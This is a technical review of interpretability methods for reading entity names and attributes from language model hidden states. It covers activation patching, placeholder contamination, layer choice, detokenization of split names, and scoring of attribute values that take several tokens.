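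The same error is harder to notice when the prompt asks for an attribute, because the output is a single value. If a researcher patches Diana's layer 2 state into a prompt about the country of "x", the model may well write "United Kingdom", which is correct for Diana even though the answer would be about Wales. Patching the same state into the description prompt as well would reveal the error.

### Placeholder contamination

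Vicuna's description of "Paris Hilton" is wrong at first, then correct, then wrong again from layer 7 on, where it describes a placeholder. "Dwayne Johnson" has a similar trace, with the right person at layers 3 to 6 and a variable from layer 8 on. For "James Bond", layer 10 gives a variable representing the number of the film in the series, which combines the entity with a variable.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this *placeholder contamination*. The patch replaces the state at "x" only from the target layer upwards, and the layers below it still hold the letter. With a target layer of 7, the process runs as follows:

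1. The model reads the target prompt and computes states for the ordinary token "x" in layers 1 to 7.
2. The researcher overwrites the layer 7 state at that position with the state from "Hilton". Everything the model computes there from layer 8 upwards builds on the patched state.
3. The model predicts the first new token from this position. Since "x" is the last token of the prompt, no other token has attended to it, and the original "x" has no influence on the prediction.
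4. The model appends the new token, usually a colon, and processes it from layer 1 upwards. In each layer, attention at the colon can read the state at the "x" position at the same depth. In layers 1 to 7 it finds the letter, and from layer 8 upwards it finds Paris Hilton.
5. Every later token goes through the same layers, so the description can draw on both.

The first token is unaffected by the original "x", but it is only a colon and contains nothing about the entity. The informative words all come from later tokens, which could attend to the original "x". Short answers don't solve the problem if the placeholder comes earlier in the prompt. For example, *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) asks Llama-2-13B whether "X" refers to one of two options, and the rest of the question can attend to the original "X" before the model answers.

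A lower target layer leaves fewer layers in which the letter can interfere. This may be why the problem only appears around layer 7, because the model probably needs several layers to interpret "x" as a variable, as it does to resolve a name.

### How strong is the evidence for contamination?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggested that contamination might explain why scores fall after layer 5, but did not quantify it. They left open whether another placeholder would help and why some models might be more susceptible. Their published traces for Pythia 12B, several of which run to layer 10, contain no descriptions of a placeholder.

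The explanation is convincing for the individual Vicuna traces, because it is hard to see how "Hilton" alone would lead to text about variables. The cause of the average decline is less clear, because the experiment always used the same layer as source and target. Moving from layer 5 to layer 10 therefore also changed the source state and left fewer layers above the patch. A direct test would keep the source state fixed and vary only the target layer and the placeholder.

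Later work gives only indirect evidence. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) compared several placeholders for a method that patches in compressed prompts. The choice of token made little difference as long as it was neutral and always tokenized the same way, but moving the patch away from the placeholder consistently reduced accuracy. However, that method trains a component to produce the patched vectors, so training can adapt them to the placeholder, which isn't possible for an unmodified state from "Hilton".

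*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) measured the earliest layer after which a model needs no further processing of a name to answer a question about it. For each model, the paper used 2,000 ordinary prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The test copied the state at the name from one layer into all higher layers and checked that the answer stayed the same. The earliest layer that passed this test averaged 4.6 in Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B (2025), although some facts needed 15 or even 20 layers.

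They then kept this state in the upper layers but replaced the lower-layer states at the name with those of another entity, such as Bill Gates. This resembles a patching readout, where the upper layers hold the right entity and the lower ones hold something else. Llama failed to give the correct answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. The contents of the lower layers therefore matter a great deal, even when the state above them was sufficient in the original run.

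But interference from Bill Gates can't be the whole reason. When Hochman and colleagues put Merkel's state into every layer, leaving no rival entity, the models still failed in 37% and 63% of cases. The model seems to need the name's own earlier states, which no placeholder can supply. If this carries over to patching readouts, a better placeholder would remove only part of the problem. The result is also a reason for caution about patching several layers at once, another remedy that Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest.

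The simplest precaution is to patch into a very early layer. In their follow-up, Hussein and colleagues patched every source layer into the first layer of the second run, so the original "x" had almost no effect on the result. They found that names typically resolve in the first half of a 40-layer model. *SelfIE* (2024) uses a different prompt, in which a placeholder precedes the request "Please repeat the previous message". It inserts the state again each time the model generates a token. This doesn't prevent contamination by itself, because the layers below the chosen one still process the original placeholder.

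### Why late source layers give worse readouts

A source state can also come from too late in the model. In the GPT-J attribute experiment, the patching readout did worse than the trained classifier almost only at late source layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which makes late states at "States" increasingly represent the token that follows the name, so the country becomes harder to extract.

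Two observations support this account. Hernandez and colleagues found in 2023 that a linear method for extracting attributes did not get worse in late layers if the attribute's value was the next token. And where the classifier does better than the patching readout on the same late states, those states evidently still contain the information, but in a form that the second run doesn't use well. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that a more flexible mapping between source and target would recover some of this information, but they did not test this.

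The decline also appears in a newer model. Li and colleagues averaged over all 32 source layers of their Llama 3 model before settling on the early ones, which gave better results.

Some methods can still read late states, though. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used questions that chain two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They took the state at "Imagine", patched it into the description prompt, and checked whether the model named John Lennon. In Llama 2 13B, the successes formed two clusters, one from early source layers and one from late source layers. The late cluster appeared almost exclusively when the state was patched in after the final layer, which is roughly the same as projecting it onto the vocabulary. If patching a late state yields nothing, vocabulary projection is therefore worth trying.

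### The grid of source and target layers

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every pair of source and target layers in GPT-J, whose 28 layers give 784 combinations for each attribute, and plotted the success rate for each one. The readout works best when both layers are in the early to middle part of the model. Success is lower whenever either layer is in the later half. For late source layers, this fits the shift towards the next token.

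They attribute the weakness of late target layers to the placeholder "x", since the value can appear anywhere in the 20 generated tokens and most of those tokens can attend to "x". Another plausible cause is too little remaining computation, since a state patched in at layer 25 of GPT-J has only three layers left to get from a country to its currency. The grid cannot separate the two causes, because a higher target layer both preserves more of the placeholder and leaves fewer layers to process the patched state.

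If the placeholder is in the middle of the prompt, a patch at a late layer can also come too late to affect the answer. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) measured this in ordinary factual prompts by replacing the state at the entity's token with the state from a prompt about another entity. This changed the answer to fit the new entity in 90–100% of cases in early and middle layers, but in only 2–4% in late layers, because the information had already moved to the end of the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the drop came at around layers 20 to 22.

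The best region of the grid differs between models. Biran and colleagues recorded the first source layer at which the intermediate entity, such as John Lennon, became readable. For questions answered correctly, the average was layer 5 of 36 in Pythia 12B, layer 7.7 of 40 in Llama 2 13B and layer 27 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. These averages range from 14% to 34% of the model's depth, so scaling a layer number to another model's depth is only a rough guide.

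Hussein and colleagues give some rules of thumb:

- Begin with the same layer for source and target.
- Move the target layer below the source layer if the prompt asks for an open-ended description.
- Avoid late target layers.
- Put the placeholder near the end of the prompt.

A lower target layer can work because early layers can often use states from later layers, even though they normally receive less processed ones. Biran and colleagues took two-fact questions that models had answered wrongly and fed a late state back into an earlier layer of the same prompt. When the best combination of layers was chosen for each question, this corrected between 32% and 66% of the errors. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Vicuna 13B with only 46 questions. They had the most success with target layers 6 to 16, and more success on average when the target layer was no later than the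 source layer.

These rules come from a few experiments, and in 2024 Hussein and colleagues still described choosing layers and prompts automatically as an open problem. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains vectors that prompt the model to write out the full name of the entity represented in a hidden state. This gives a layer-by-layer view of the entity, but it requires training.

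### What can a layer sweep establish?

Suppose a researcher patches Diana's state from layer 2 into layer 20 and the output has nothing to do with her. The source layer may be too early, the target layer may be too late, or the model may lack information about her. The researcher can't tell which from a single failed pair of layers, so the failure is very weak evidence about what information the model has.

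A single success is more informative, but narrow. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for teaching interpretability, lets learners patch one layer and position between a pair of prompts. As stated in its description, such a patch can show that the output depended on the information at that site. It can't show that the information is stored only there, or that the site matters for other prompts. Those claims require a sweep over many layers, positions and prompts.

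Researchers often use sweeps to find the earliest layer at which an entity becomes readable. This estimate is sensitive to noise, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Layer-Order Inversion*. Patches from early source layers can produce nearly random text, which often mentions well-known countries and cities. If one of these is the target entity, the sweep records a success at a layer where the state may not contain it.

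Their GPT-J results show that filtering the outputs can change whether the final answer or the intermediate entity appears to become readable first. They read the state at the last token of the entity named in a two-fact question. In the raw outputs, the final answer became readable at layer 3.8 on average, before the intermediate entity at layer 4.4. After they discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question, the order reversed, with the intermediate entity at layer 5.3 and the answer at 5.6. Milder filters changed the overall results little. The filtered numbers aren't necessarily accurate either, because discarding most of the outputs would push the earliest success to a later layer even if the selection were random.

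Failure at every pair of source and target layers is stronger evidence of a knowledge gap than failure at one pair, but it doesn't establish one. Biran and colleagues tried all source and target layers on questions where the model had correctly answered both the full question and its first step. They could not read the intermediate entity in 25% to 54% of these cases, depending on the model, and they describe their results as lower bounds.

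Hochman and colleagues had even less success with the same kind of description prompt. They looked for the full name of the entity in the question and found it for only 12.9% of the facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.1% in Qwen3 8B, although the models recalled all of these facts. They conclude that a model can often retrieve an attribute without passing through a state from which this method could read the entity's name. That may be right, but the choice of source layers probably contributed to the low rates. They tried every target layer, but took source states only from the layers their analysis had identified as necessary for the fact. Those layers usually end early, so a name that becomes readable a few layers later would be missed.

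Searching more layers reduces such misses but makes correct answers by chance more likely. With three generated texts per layer pair, as in Biran and colleagues' experiment, a full sweep of a 40-layer model produces 4,800 texts for a single question. One isolated success among them is weak evidence, but a block of neighbouring successes is more convincing because adjacent layers usually hold similar states. Choosing the layer pair on one set of entities and measuring its accuracy on another is safer still, because it avoids picking the luckiest pair for each entity.

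## How does the tokenization of an entity's name affect the readout?

A layer sweep assumes that the state comes from the right token, and the tokenizer determines which token that is. The tokenizer of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model from 2023, splits "Mandelbrot" into four tokens: "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t". Most readouts would take the state at the final "t", which can work only if the model has combined the four tokens into a representation of the name at that position by the layer the researcher reads.

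Most names come in several pieces. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski counted tokens in CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset of news text with labelled names. With the tokenizer of the Pythia models, 87% of the name mentions in the test set had two or more tokens, and the median was three. (Attribute values also split into tokens, but there the difficulty is to get all the pieces out of the model.)

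### States from the middle of a name

Morand and colleagues trained a decoder, the Entity Lens, that turns a hidden state into the name it appears to represent. They applied it to Phi-2's states for the text "The City of Lights iconic landmark". The decoder produced "City of Lights" from the state at "Lights" for every layer shown between 6 and 26. From the state at "of", it produced "City" or "City of", except for the last layer, where it produced "City of Edmonton".

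A researcher who reads one token too early could get a fluent answer about Edmonton. Reading from a later source layer corrects the Smithsonian error at "Smith" but not the Edmonton error, because the token being read is "of" and "Lights" comes after it.

The fragments of a single word behave similarly. In Morand and colleagues' trace for "Mandelbrot", the first fragment mostly gives "Mand", the second "Mandel" or "Mandelbrot", the third mostly "Mandelbro", and the last "Mandelbrot" at every layer shown. The trace can overstate how much the early fragments encode, because the decoder could also copy the name from the sentence. It produced "Mandelbrot" even from the state at "and", which comes before the name and so cannot encode it.

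Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found in *Defragmenting Language Models* that models tend to assemble the beginnings of a word step by step before the whole word. A state in the middle of a name can therefore represent a shorter word or name, such as "Mandel". Sometimes, though, the first fragments leave little doubt about the full name. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that a model may already have identified the Eiffel Tower after reading "The", "E" and "iff". But this depends on the context and how common the name is, so the last token remains the safer choice.

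### How a model joins the fragments

Interpretability researchers call the joining of fragments *detokenization*. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested in *From Tokens to Words* whether it happens at a word's last token. They gave Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model from 2023, 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and an equal number of nonsense words made by shuffling the same tokens. A nearest-neighbour classifier applied to the model's hidden states at the last token told the two groups apart with 89% accuracy at layer 13. It reached only 61% at the second-to-last token of longer words. The state at the last token evidently encodes that the pieces form a word.

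To find out whether the state also identifies the word, Kaplan and colleagues ran three tests:

- They took words that the tokenizer keeps whole and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then looked for the vocabulary token whose *input* embedding best matched the state at the last fragment. (Ordinary vocabulary projection uses the output matrix instead.) The best match was the original word in more than 80% of cases around layer 15, and in 93.2% at one layer or another.
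- They introduced typos, which also break a word into fragments. "Develoment", for instance, becomes "de", "vel" and "oment". The best match was the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time at the best layers, and 66% of the time at one layer or another.
- For words that the tokenizer always splits, the vocabulary has no single token to compare with. Here they used a patching readout with the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", where the state at the word's last token replaces "X". States from layers 5 to 7 made the model write out the whole word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer worked.

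Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no internal entry for the words in that last group, but the prompt may also have missed words that the model does recognise. The 22.6% includes both readout failures and words that have no entry. Llama3-8B and Yi-6B succeeded with more of the words, so the figure also depends on the model.

Joining the fragments seems to take two steps. In layers 1 and 2, counting from zero, the last fragment attends to the preceding fragments much more strongly than an unsplit word attends to the word before it. In later layers, it attends to them very little. The MLPs then add a vector that represents the whole word. For words split before an ending such as "ing", Kaplan and colleagues removed only the MLP outputs that projected to the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while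 removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect.

They also tested how splitting a name affects factual recall, using countries whose names are single tokens. Llama2-7B completed "The capital of [country] is" correctly for 95% of the unsplit names and 88% of the same names split in two. Removing random MLP outputs lowered accuracy on the split names to 74%, and removing those that projected to the country's name lowered it to 41%. So when a model fails to join the fragments, it often fails to recall the fact too. However, the MLP outputs that projected to the country's name could also have carried other information about the country, which may explain part of the drop.

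### Two steps at layer 1

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) located these two steps more precisely. They also split whole words artificially, so that the unsplit word's state could serve as a reference. Their measure, *canonicity*, is the cosine similarity between the state at the last fragment and the state of the unsplit word, taken at layer 30 of Llama2-7B. The model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction for the unsplit word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth.

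The way a word is split into tokens can greatly change what a model predicts next. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama2-7B continues much as it does after the whole word, for example with "technology". When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began the word "draft" or "diet". Any readout from the state at that "d" would be misleading.

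Busigin and Pinter then paired splits whose fragments joined successfully with splits whose fragments did not. Some pairs share the last fragment, such as "po|or", which succeeds, and "err|or", which fails. Others share the first, such as a successful split of "folder" and a failed split of "food" that both begin with "fo". They copied the output of a single component from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word.

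| Copied component, at the last fragment | Pairs that share the last fragment | Pairs that share the first fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 1 | 53% of the gap | 1% of the gap |
| MLP output, layer 1 | less than 28% of the gap | 53% of the gap |

When the words differ in their first fragment, attention has to bring in the missing information from another position. If they differ in their last fragment instead, attention brings in nearly the same vector for both words, and the MLP produces the difference between them. The layer 1 attention output alone points only very weakly towards the whole word. It mostly carries the identity of the previous token, which the MLP combines with the last fragment.

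The two studies disagree about the MLP's role. Kaplan and colleagues think it retrieves the word from a kind of internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP's output up and down, saw canonicity change smoothly, and concluded that the MLP doesn't look up discrete entries. This test seems too weak to settle the matter, because gradually scaling the output of a lookup would also have a gradual effect. Kaplan and colleagues also describe their lexicon as soft, combining several vectors. The distinction would matter for unfamiliar names, which would have no entry in a lexicon but might still be assembled by a more general process.

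### How many layers do the fragments need?

Longer words need more layers before the last fragment holds enough information. Busigin and Pinter measured this in twelve models released between 2019 and 2024. The table covers seven of them and gives the first layer at which copying the whole state at the last fragment closed at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Layers | Position encoding | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
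|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | Rotary | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama2-7B | 32 | Rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | Rotary | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | Rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 30 | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Learned | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | Learned | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The difference correlates with the type of position encoding, which is how a model represents token order. Rotary encoding and ALiBi build the distance between two tokens directly into attention. Learned encoding gives each position its own vector, so the model has to compute the distance from those vectors. Busigin and Pinter suspect that this extra step slows down attention to the preceding fragment, but they have not tested the explanation.

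These layers are much earlier than those at which Kaplan and colleagues could match the state of a split word to its embedding. The two results can both be right, because a match requires the state to already resemble the word's embedding, whereas copying the state into another run only requires that the remaining layers can finish processing it.

The table suggests that a source layer late enough for a two-token name may be too early for a four-token one, especially in GPT-2 or OPT. Reading every name at layer 5 of GPT-2 XL will probably produce many states that represent little more than the name's last fragment. Names may need even more layers than the table indicates, because the model must first join the fragments into words and then identify the person they refer to.

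Busigin and Pinter studied only words that the tokenizer can keep whole, and they say they cannot tell whether the mechanism applies to proper names that always take several tokens. It is also unclear whether names of several words, such as "Will Smith", behave like split words or like ordinary phrases. As a control, they copied the attention output at layer 1 between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". This closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

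GPT-2's weights suggest that the model uses some of the same components to join the words of a name as it does to join the fragments of a split word. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, calculated how strongly each attention head in the first layer responds to every pair of tokens, without running the model on any text. For one head, the preceding tokens with the highest scores for "Jackson" were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The same head also gives a high score to "al" before "iens", as in "aliens". The weights alone don't show how well the joining works for any particular name.

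### The last token loses its neighbours

Feucht and colleagues (2024) found that the state at "Wars" mostly doesn't contain "Star" in a recognisable form. They trained linear classifiers on ordinary text to predict, from a single hidden state, the token at that position and the tokens before it. They then applied these classifiers to names from about 5,000 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b had answered correctly, and did the same for Llama-3-8b.

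At most positions, the classifiers could still identify the current and preceding tokens after the early layers. Within those layers, their accuracy fell sharply at the last token of a name, but not at its first or middle tokens. Feucht and colleagues call this drop *token erasure* and interpret it as a trace of the model replacing separate tokens with a representation of the whole name. The same drop occurred at the last tokens of ordinary multi-token words and of names in Wikipedia articles.

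Erasure is a good sign for anyone reading attributes. If a projection of the state at "Wars" no longer ranks "Star" or "Wars" highly, the model may now represent the film series instead. But the classifiers' failure shows only that the simple, token-by-token form is gone, and the model may still keep the fragments in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

Feucht and colleagues used the effect to build a score that is higher for token sequences with stronger erasure. The score cannot test whether a model has combined a particular name's tokens into one unit, because it misses most multi-token words. On Wikipedia text, it identified less than 2% of them in Llama-2-7b and an even smaller share in Llama-3-8b. The study also includes only entities the models knew, so it doesn't show what happens at the end of an unfamiliar name.

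### How much of a name does the last token hold?

Morand and colleagues tested this directly with the Entity Lens. They took the state at the last token of a name and fed it to the same model in place of a word, followed by a *task vector*, which they trained separately for each layer to make the model write out the name. They kept the model's own weights fixed and counted an answer only if it matched the name exactly. They tested nine models from the Pythia and Phi families, the newest from 2024.

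The best models recovered up to about 65% of the names from the last token alone, and states from the middle layers worked best. When the decoder could also see the original sentence, Phi-2 recovered 93%. Most of that improvement probably comes from copying, since the decoder only has to find the right name in the sentence.

As a control, new task vectors were trained to recover random sequences of three tokens, the median length of a name. Phi-2 recovered only 9% of them from the last token alone and 19% with the sentence available. The state at the end of a name therefore isn't a general record of the preceding tokens. It seems to identify the name as a unit, which the model can then spell out.

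A name's frequency affected the readout more than its length in every model. Morand and colleagues compared the two by sorting the names by number of tokens and by frequency in the Pile, a large public text collection, although longer names also tend to be rarer. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile but the Phi models were not, so for Phi the count is only a proxy for how often a name appeared in training. A famous name split into four tokens may therefore be easier to read out than an obscure one split into two, and a high token count alone is a poor explanation for a failed readout.

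Morand and colleagues conclude that models do not generally store a whole name in the state of its last token. This holds for its spelling, but they go too far when they take the result as a challenge to the idea that the state contains the entity's full meaning. Some of the failures that they list are near misses:

| Name in the text | Decoder's answer |
|---|---|
| Rangoon | Yangon |
| Major | John Major |
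| Wenchang | Changsha |
| Guenther Huber | Peter Huber |
| Kim Pan Keun | Lee Dong-kook |

"Yangon" is the current name of the same city, so the state must have encoded the right city even though the answer counts as wrong. "Changsha" is a different city in China, and "Lee Dong-kook" is a different Korean footballer. In these last two cases the state, or the decoder's use of it, conveyed the kind of entity but not which one. An attribute readout could return the right country or sport but the wrong date of birth.

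The Entity Lens is not a training-free readout, because its task vectors are learned from thousands of labelled names, but it helps show what a state contains. If it recovers a name from a state where a patching readout fails, the information was available. If both fail, the state may still identify the entity in some other form. Morand and colleagues also optimised vectors from scratch and could make one vector encode almost any name of reasonable length. The size of a hidden state therefore doesn't explain why names so often can't be recovered from the model's own states.

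### Capitals, spaces and misspellings

Because the tokenizer works on exact characters, small changes in spelling can move token boundaries. Feucht and colleagues note that Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. A program that uses the lower-case token count to find the end of the capitalised name will read two positions too far. It can avoid this error by finding the name's last character in the full tokenized text and reading the token that contains it.

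Spaces have a similar effect, since many tokenizers assign a word different tokens with and without a leading space. The first word of a prompt may therefore start from a different vector than the same word in mid-sentence. In Kamoda and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2, the attention head that links "Jackson" to "Michael" gives high scores to both forms, and another head links "iens" to both "sap" and "Sap". GPT-2's first layer can therefore treat such variants alike, but this evidence concerns attention in a model from 2019, not the readout.

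The Entity Lens fails on some names written in capitals. From the last token of "WARSAW" it produced "WAWRZAWA", which resembles the city's Polish name, and from the last token of "IGLS" it produced "GLIS". Both examples come from a random sample of errors, so they illustrate how the lens fails on such names but not how often.

The best evidence on misspellings is Kaplan and colleagues' typo test, in which they recovered misspelled words about half as often as correctly spelled words that they had split. Splitting a country's name also made the model somewhat less accurate when asked for its capital, so a spelling variant can harm both the readout and the model's ordinary answer. A researcher can separate the two effects by asking the model the same question with the name written exactly as in the source prompt. If the model answers correctly for "Hawaii" but not for "hawaii", a failed readout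 from "hawaii" doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, and the readout isn't solely at fault.

None of these experiments compares attribute readouts for several spellings of one entity's name. Such a comparison would need only a list of names, each in two or three forms, and the same target prompt.

### Does averaging the tokens help?

If the last token doesn't hold the whole name, it seems natural to average the states of all its tokens:

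$$\bar h^{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\ell}$$

Morand and colleagues found that averaging the vectors of a name's tokens helped the decoder recover names from Phi-2. The gain was largest for the vectors that enter the first layer, where the recovery rate rose from 33% to 51%. Averaging these vectors keeps every fragment of the name but loses the order, so the decoder produced "YALIT" for "ITALY".

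However, averaging made attributes harder to read. Morand and colleagues trained a linear map on 50 examples to get from a landmark to its country. Using the unmodified state of the last token, the map was right in 74% of test cases at its best layer. It did worse with averaged states and with states first passed through a linear layer trained to make names easier to recover. The last token probably carries most of what the model has retrieved about the landmark, and averaging dilutes this with states from earlier fragments. These results come from trained maps on one small model, but they give no reason to average when reading attributes.

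Kaplan and colleagues found something similar when they added whole words to Llama2-7B's vocabulary. They built each new entry from either the state at the word's last token or the average of its fragments' embeddings, with a short round of training in both cases. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted 51.9% of all tokens correctly with the first kind of entry and 47.3% with the second, compared with 52.2% for the original model.

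### Patching every token of the name

Another remedy is to copy the states of all the name's tokens. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) tests this on ordinary prompts. It replaces a name with another, which weakens the model's preference for the correct description, then copies in the original name's states at every position of the name. Restoration, where 1 means the preference has fully returned, was 0.93 at layer 12 and 0.90 at layer 15, but only 0.17 at layer 20 and about zero at layer 24. Patching a single entity token produces a similar drop in late layers.

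This works only if the two names have the same number of tokens, as they did for 86% of the name spans in the experiment. In a patching readout, the target prompt would need one placeholder for each token of the name, so names of different lengths would need different versions of the prompt.

Patching every token also changes what a correct answer shows. If the researcher copies the vectors that enter the first layer, the second run receives the same input as if someone had typed the name, so the answer reveals nothing about any later state. If the vectors come from an early layer, the second run can still join the name's fragments itself. Patching every token can help test whether the model knows an attribute, but it is less suitable for testing whether the last token's state identifies the entity.

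*On Entity Identification in Language Models* describes another way to get a fuller state from a single position. The researcher repeats the sentence in the prompt and takes the state at the last token of the entity's second mention. Even the first token of that mention can draw on the full name in the first copy, so the choice of token may matter less. But the state can also carry information from the rest of the sentence, so if the sentence mentions the attribute, a correct answer may come from the text rather than the model's memory.

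### Checking that the name came together

Busigin and Pinter show that whether the fragments have joined can be detected in early layers. They averaged the states of successful splits and of failed ones, then scored splits using the difference between the two averages. At layer 2 of Llama2-7B, a successful split scored higher than a failed one in 94% of random pairings for isolated words and 97% for words in sentences. Across all twelve models, the figures were 76–94% for isolated words and 86–99% for words in sentences. The comparison leaves out the middle 60% of cases, which would be harder to classify. The method also needs labelled splits of words that have a single-token form, so it may not work for "Mandelbrot".

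Kaplan and colleagues' repetition prompt needs no training and works with any name. The researcher patches the state at the name's last token into "Repeat this word twice" and checks whether the model writes the whole name. For "Will Smith", an output of "Smith" isn't enough, because a state that represents only the last token would also produce it. If the model repeats the full name but the attribute readout still fails, poorly combined name tokens are an unlikely cause, and the next thing to check is the choice of target prompt or layer.

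If the readout doesn't produce the entity's name, the result is harder to interpret. The prompt failed at every layer for more than a fifth of ordinary words, and Hochman and colleagues' description prompt missed the full name for about nine facts in ten. Before drawing conclusions about the model's knowledge, a researcher can read a later source layer or try a spelling that the tokenizer splits into fewer tokens.

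## Why are attribute values of several tokens hard to read?

Vocabulary projection scores single tokens, and GPT-J's vocabulary has no single token for "New York City". Even when a hidden state identifies the United States, this attribute value can appear only as "New", "York" and "City", at three separate places in a ranking of about 50,000 tokens.

### Why the pieces don't add up

Suppose that projecting the state at "States" gives these invented scores:

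| Token | Score |
|---|---|
| New | 9 |
| City | 6 |
| Mexico | 5 |
| York | 4 |
| Delhi | 4 |

The top token, "New", fits New York City, New Delhi and New Mexico equally well, and "York" and "Delhi" have the same score. Adding the token scores gives New York City 19 and New Delhi 13, but only because New York City has a third token. Dividing by the number of tokens puts New Delhi ahead, with 6.5 to New York City's 6.3. By either method, "New Mexico City", which doesn't exist, scores higher than "New York City". Sums also ignore token order, so the novelist Henry James and anyone called James Henry get the same total.

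A language model computes the probability of a phrase one token at a time:

$$P(\text{New York City}) = P(\text{New}) \times P(\text{York} \mid \text{New}) \times P(\text{City} \mid \text{New York})$$

Projection estimates the first factor at best. Its score for "York" reflects how likely "York" is to come next, whereas the formula uses the probability of "York" after "New". The J-lens can give "York" a high score because it also measures effects on later tokens, but it still produces a list of separate tokens.

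*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* tests how much information is lost when a word is broken into pieces. It takes 500 words that five models each store as a single token, splits each word in two (such as "air" and "port"), and checks whether a vector built from the fragments is closest to the J-lens direction of the original word. Averaging the two fragments gave the right word in 23% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Using the first fragment alone gave it in 29% to 58%. In Gemma-3-12B, including the second fragment made the result worse.

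### When is the first token enough?

The usual workaround is to look only for the value's first token. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues used this criterion for 47 attributes in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023). For each attribute, they approximated the model's step from entity to value with a single linear map, averaged over eight example facts. They counted a match when the map's top token was the same as the full model's next token.

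This works if the possible values all start differently. Hernandez and colleagues counted how many distinct first tokens the values in their dataset have under each model's tokenizer:

| Attribute | Distinct values | First tokens, GPT-J | First tokens, LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 163 | 152 |
| Occupation of a person | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Constellation of a star | 31 | 29 | 27 |
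| CEO of a company | 287 | 208 | 194 |
| University of a person | 69 | 37 | 35 |
| Father of a person | 968 | 400 | 377 |

The paper concludes that many attributes have few or no values that share a first token. For 26 of the 47 attributes, every value had its own first token in all three models tested. In GPT-J, the first token uniquely identifies 93% of an attribute's values on average.

That average overstates how often the first token identifies a value, because it divides the number of distinct first tokens by the number of values. LLaMA's tokenizer splits years into digits, so all 15 presidential birth years in the dataset start with the token "1". Hernandez and colleagues record this as 1 in 15, although the first token identifies none of the years. They left the two year attributes out of LLaMA's average. The 69 university names have 37 distinct first tokens, so between 5 and 36 of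 the names have a first token that no other name shares.

Shared first tokens inflate a score most when many values begin with the same one. Many university names begin with "University of", so a readout that returned "University" for everyone could match often without identifying where anyone studied. Hernandez and colleagues warn about this case, and their linear map matched the model on 64% of university questions. Fathers' names also share first tokens, but they are spread across 400 different ones, so no single guess would match often. The map matched the model on only 7% of questions about fathers.

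A list without collisions can still produce false hits. The count only compares values with one another, so it doesn't catch cases where "New" ranks high because the text is about to mention a new law. The check is most reliable for a short, closed list of values with distinctive first tokens. Collisions have to be counted separately for each tokenizer, and LLaMA-13B has more of them than GPT-J in every row of the table.

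### Other forms of the same value

Looking for one exact token also produces false misses. As with entity names, a leading space can change the tokens, so a tokenizer may keep " Madrid" whole but split "Madrid" into "Mad" and "rid". A researcher who tokenizes "Madrid" without the space could then search for "Mad" and miss " Madrid" at the top of the list. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* avoids this by tokenizing every concept with a space in front, as it would appear in running text.

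Capital letters, synonyms and other languages cause the same problem. If a projection ranks "Germany" first for a French sentence about Berlin, the country is right, but a search for "Allemagne" will miss it. The trained decoder's answer of "Yangon" for "Rangoon" also failed an exact match.

The remedy is to list the acceptable forms before looking at any output. If the forms begin with different tokens, the probabilities of those tokens can be added, because only one of them can come next. Adding the scores of the pieces of "New York City" makes no sense, because those pieces come one after another. Each additional form also raises the chance of an accidental match, so the same list should be tried on unrelated entities.

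### What patching gains, and what string matching costs

A patching readout is not limited to single tokens because it generates text. After the model generates "New", it computes the next token from "New", the target prompt and the patched state, so nobody has to pick "York" out of a list of unrelated words.

Grading the answer then becomes difficult. Ghandeharioun and colleagues limited generation to 20 tokens as a compromise between using less computation and allowing for fluent answers that don't start with the value.

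A search for the value anywhere in those tokens also matches incidental mentions. If the value is "Toronto" and the model writes "Montreal, followed by Toronto", the answer is wrong but counts as correct. A search that ignores word boundaries would also find "India" in "Indiana" and, when the attribute is the phase of a substance, "gas" in "Las Vegas".

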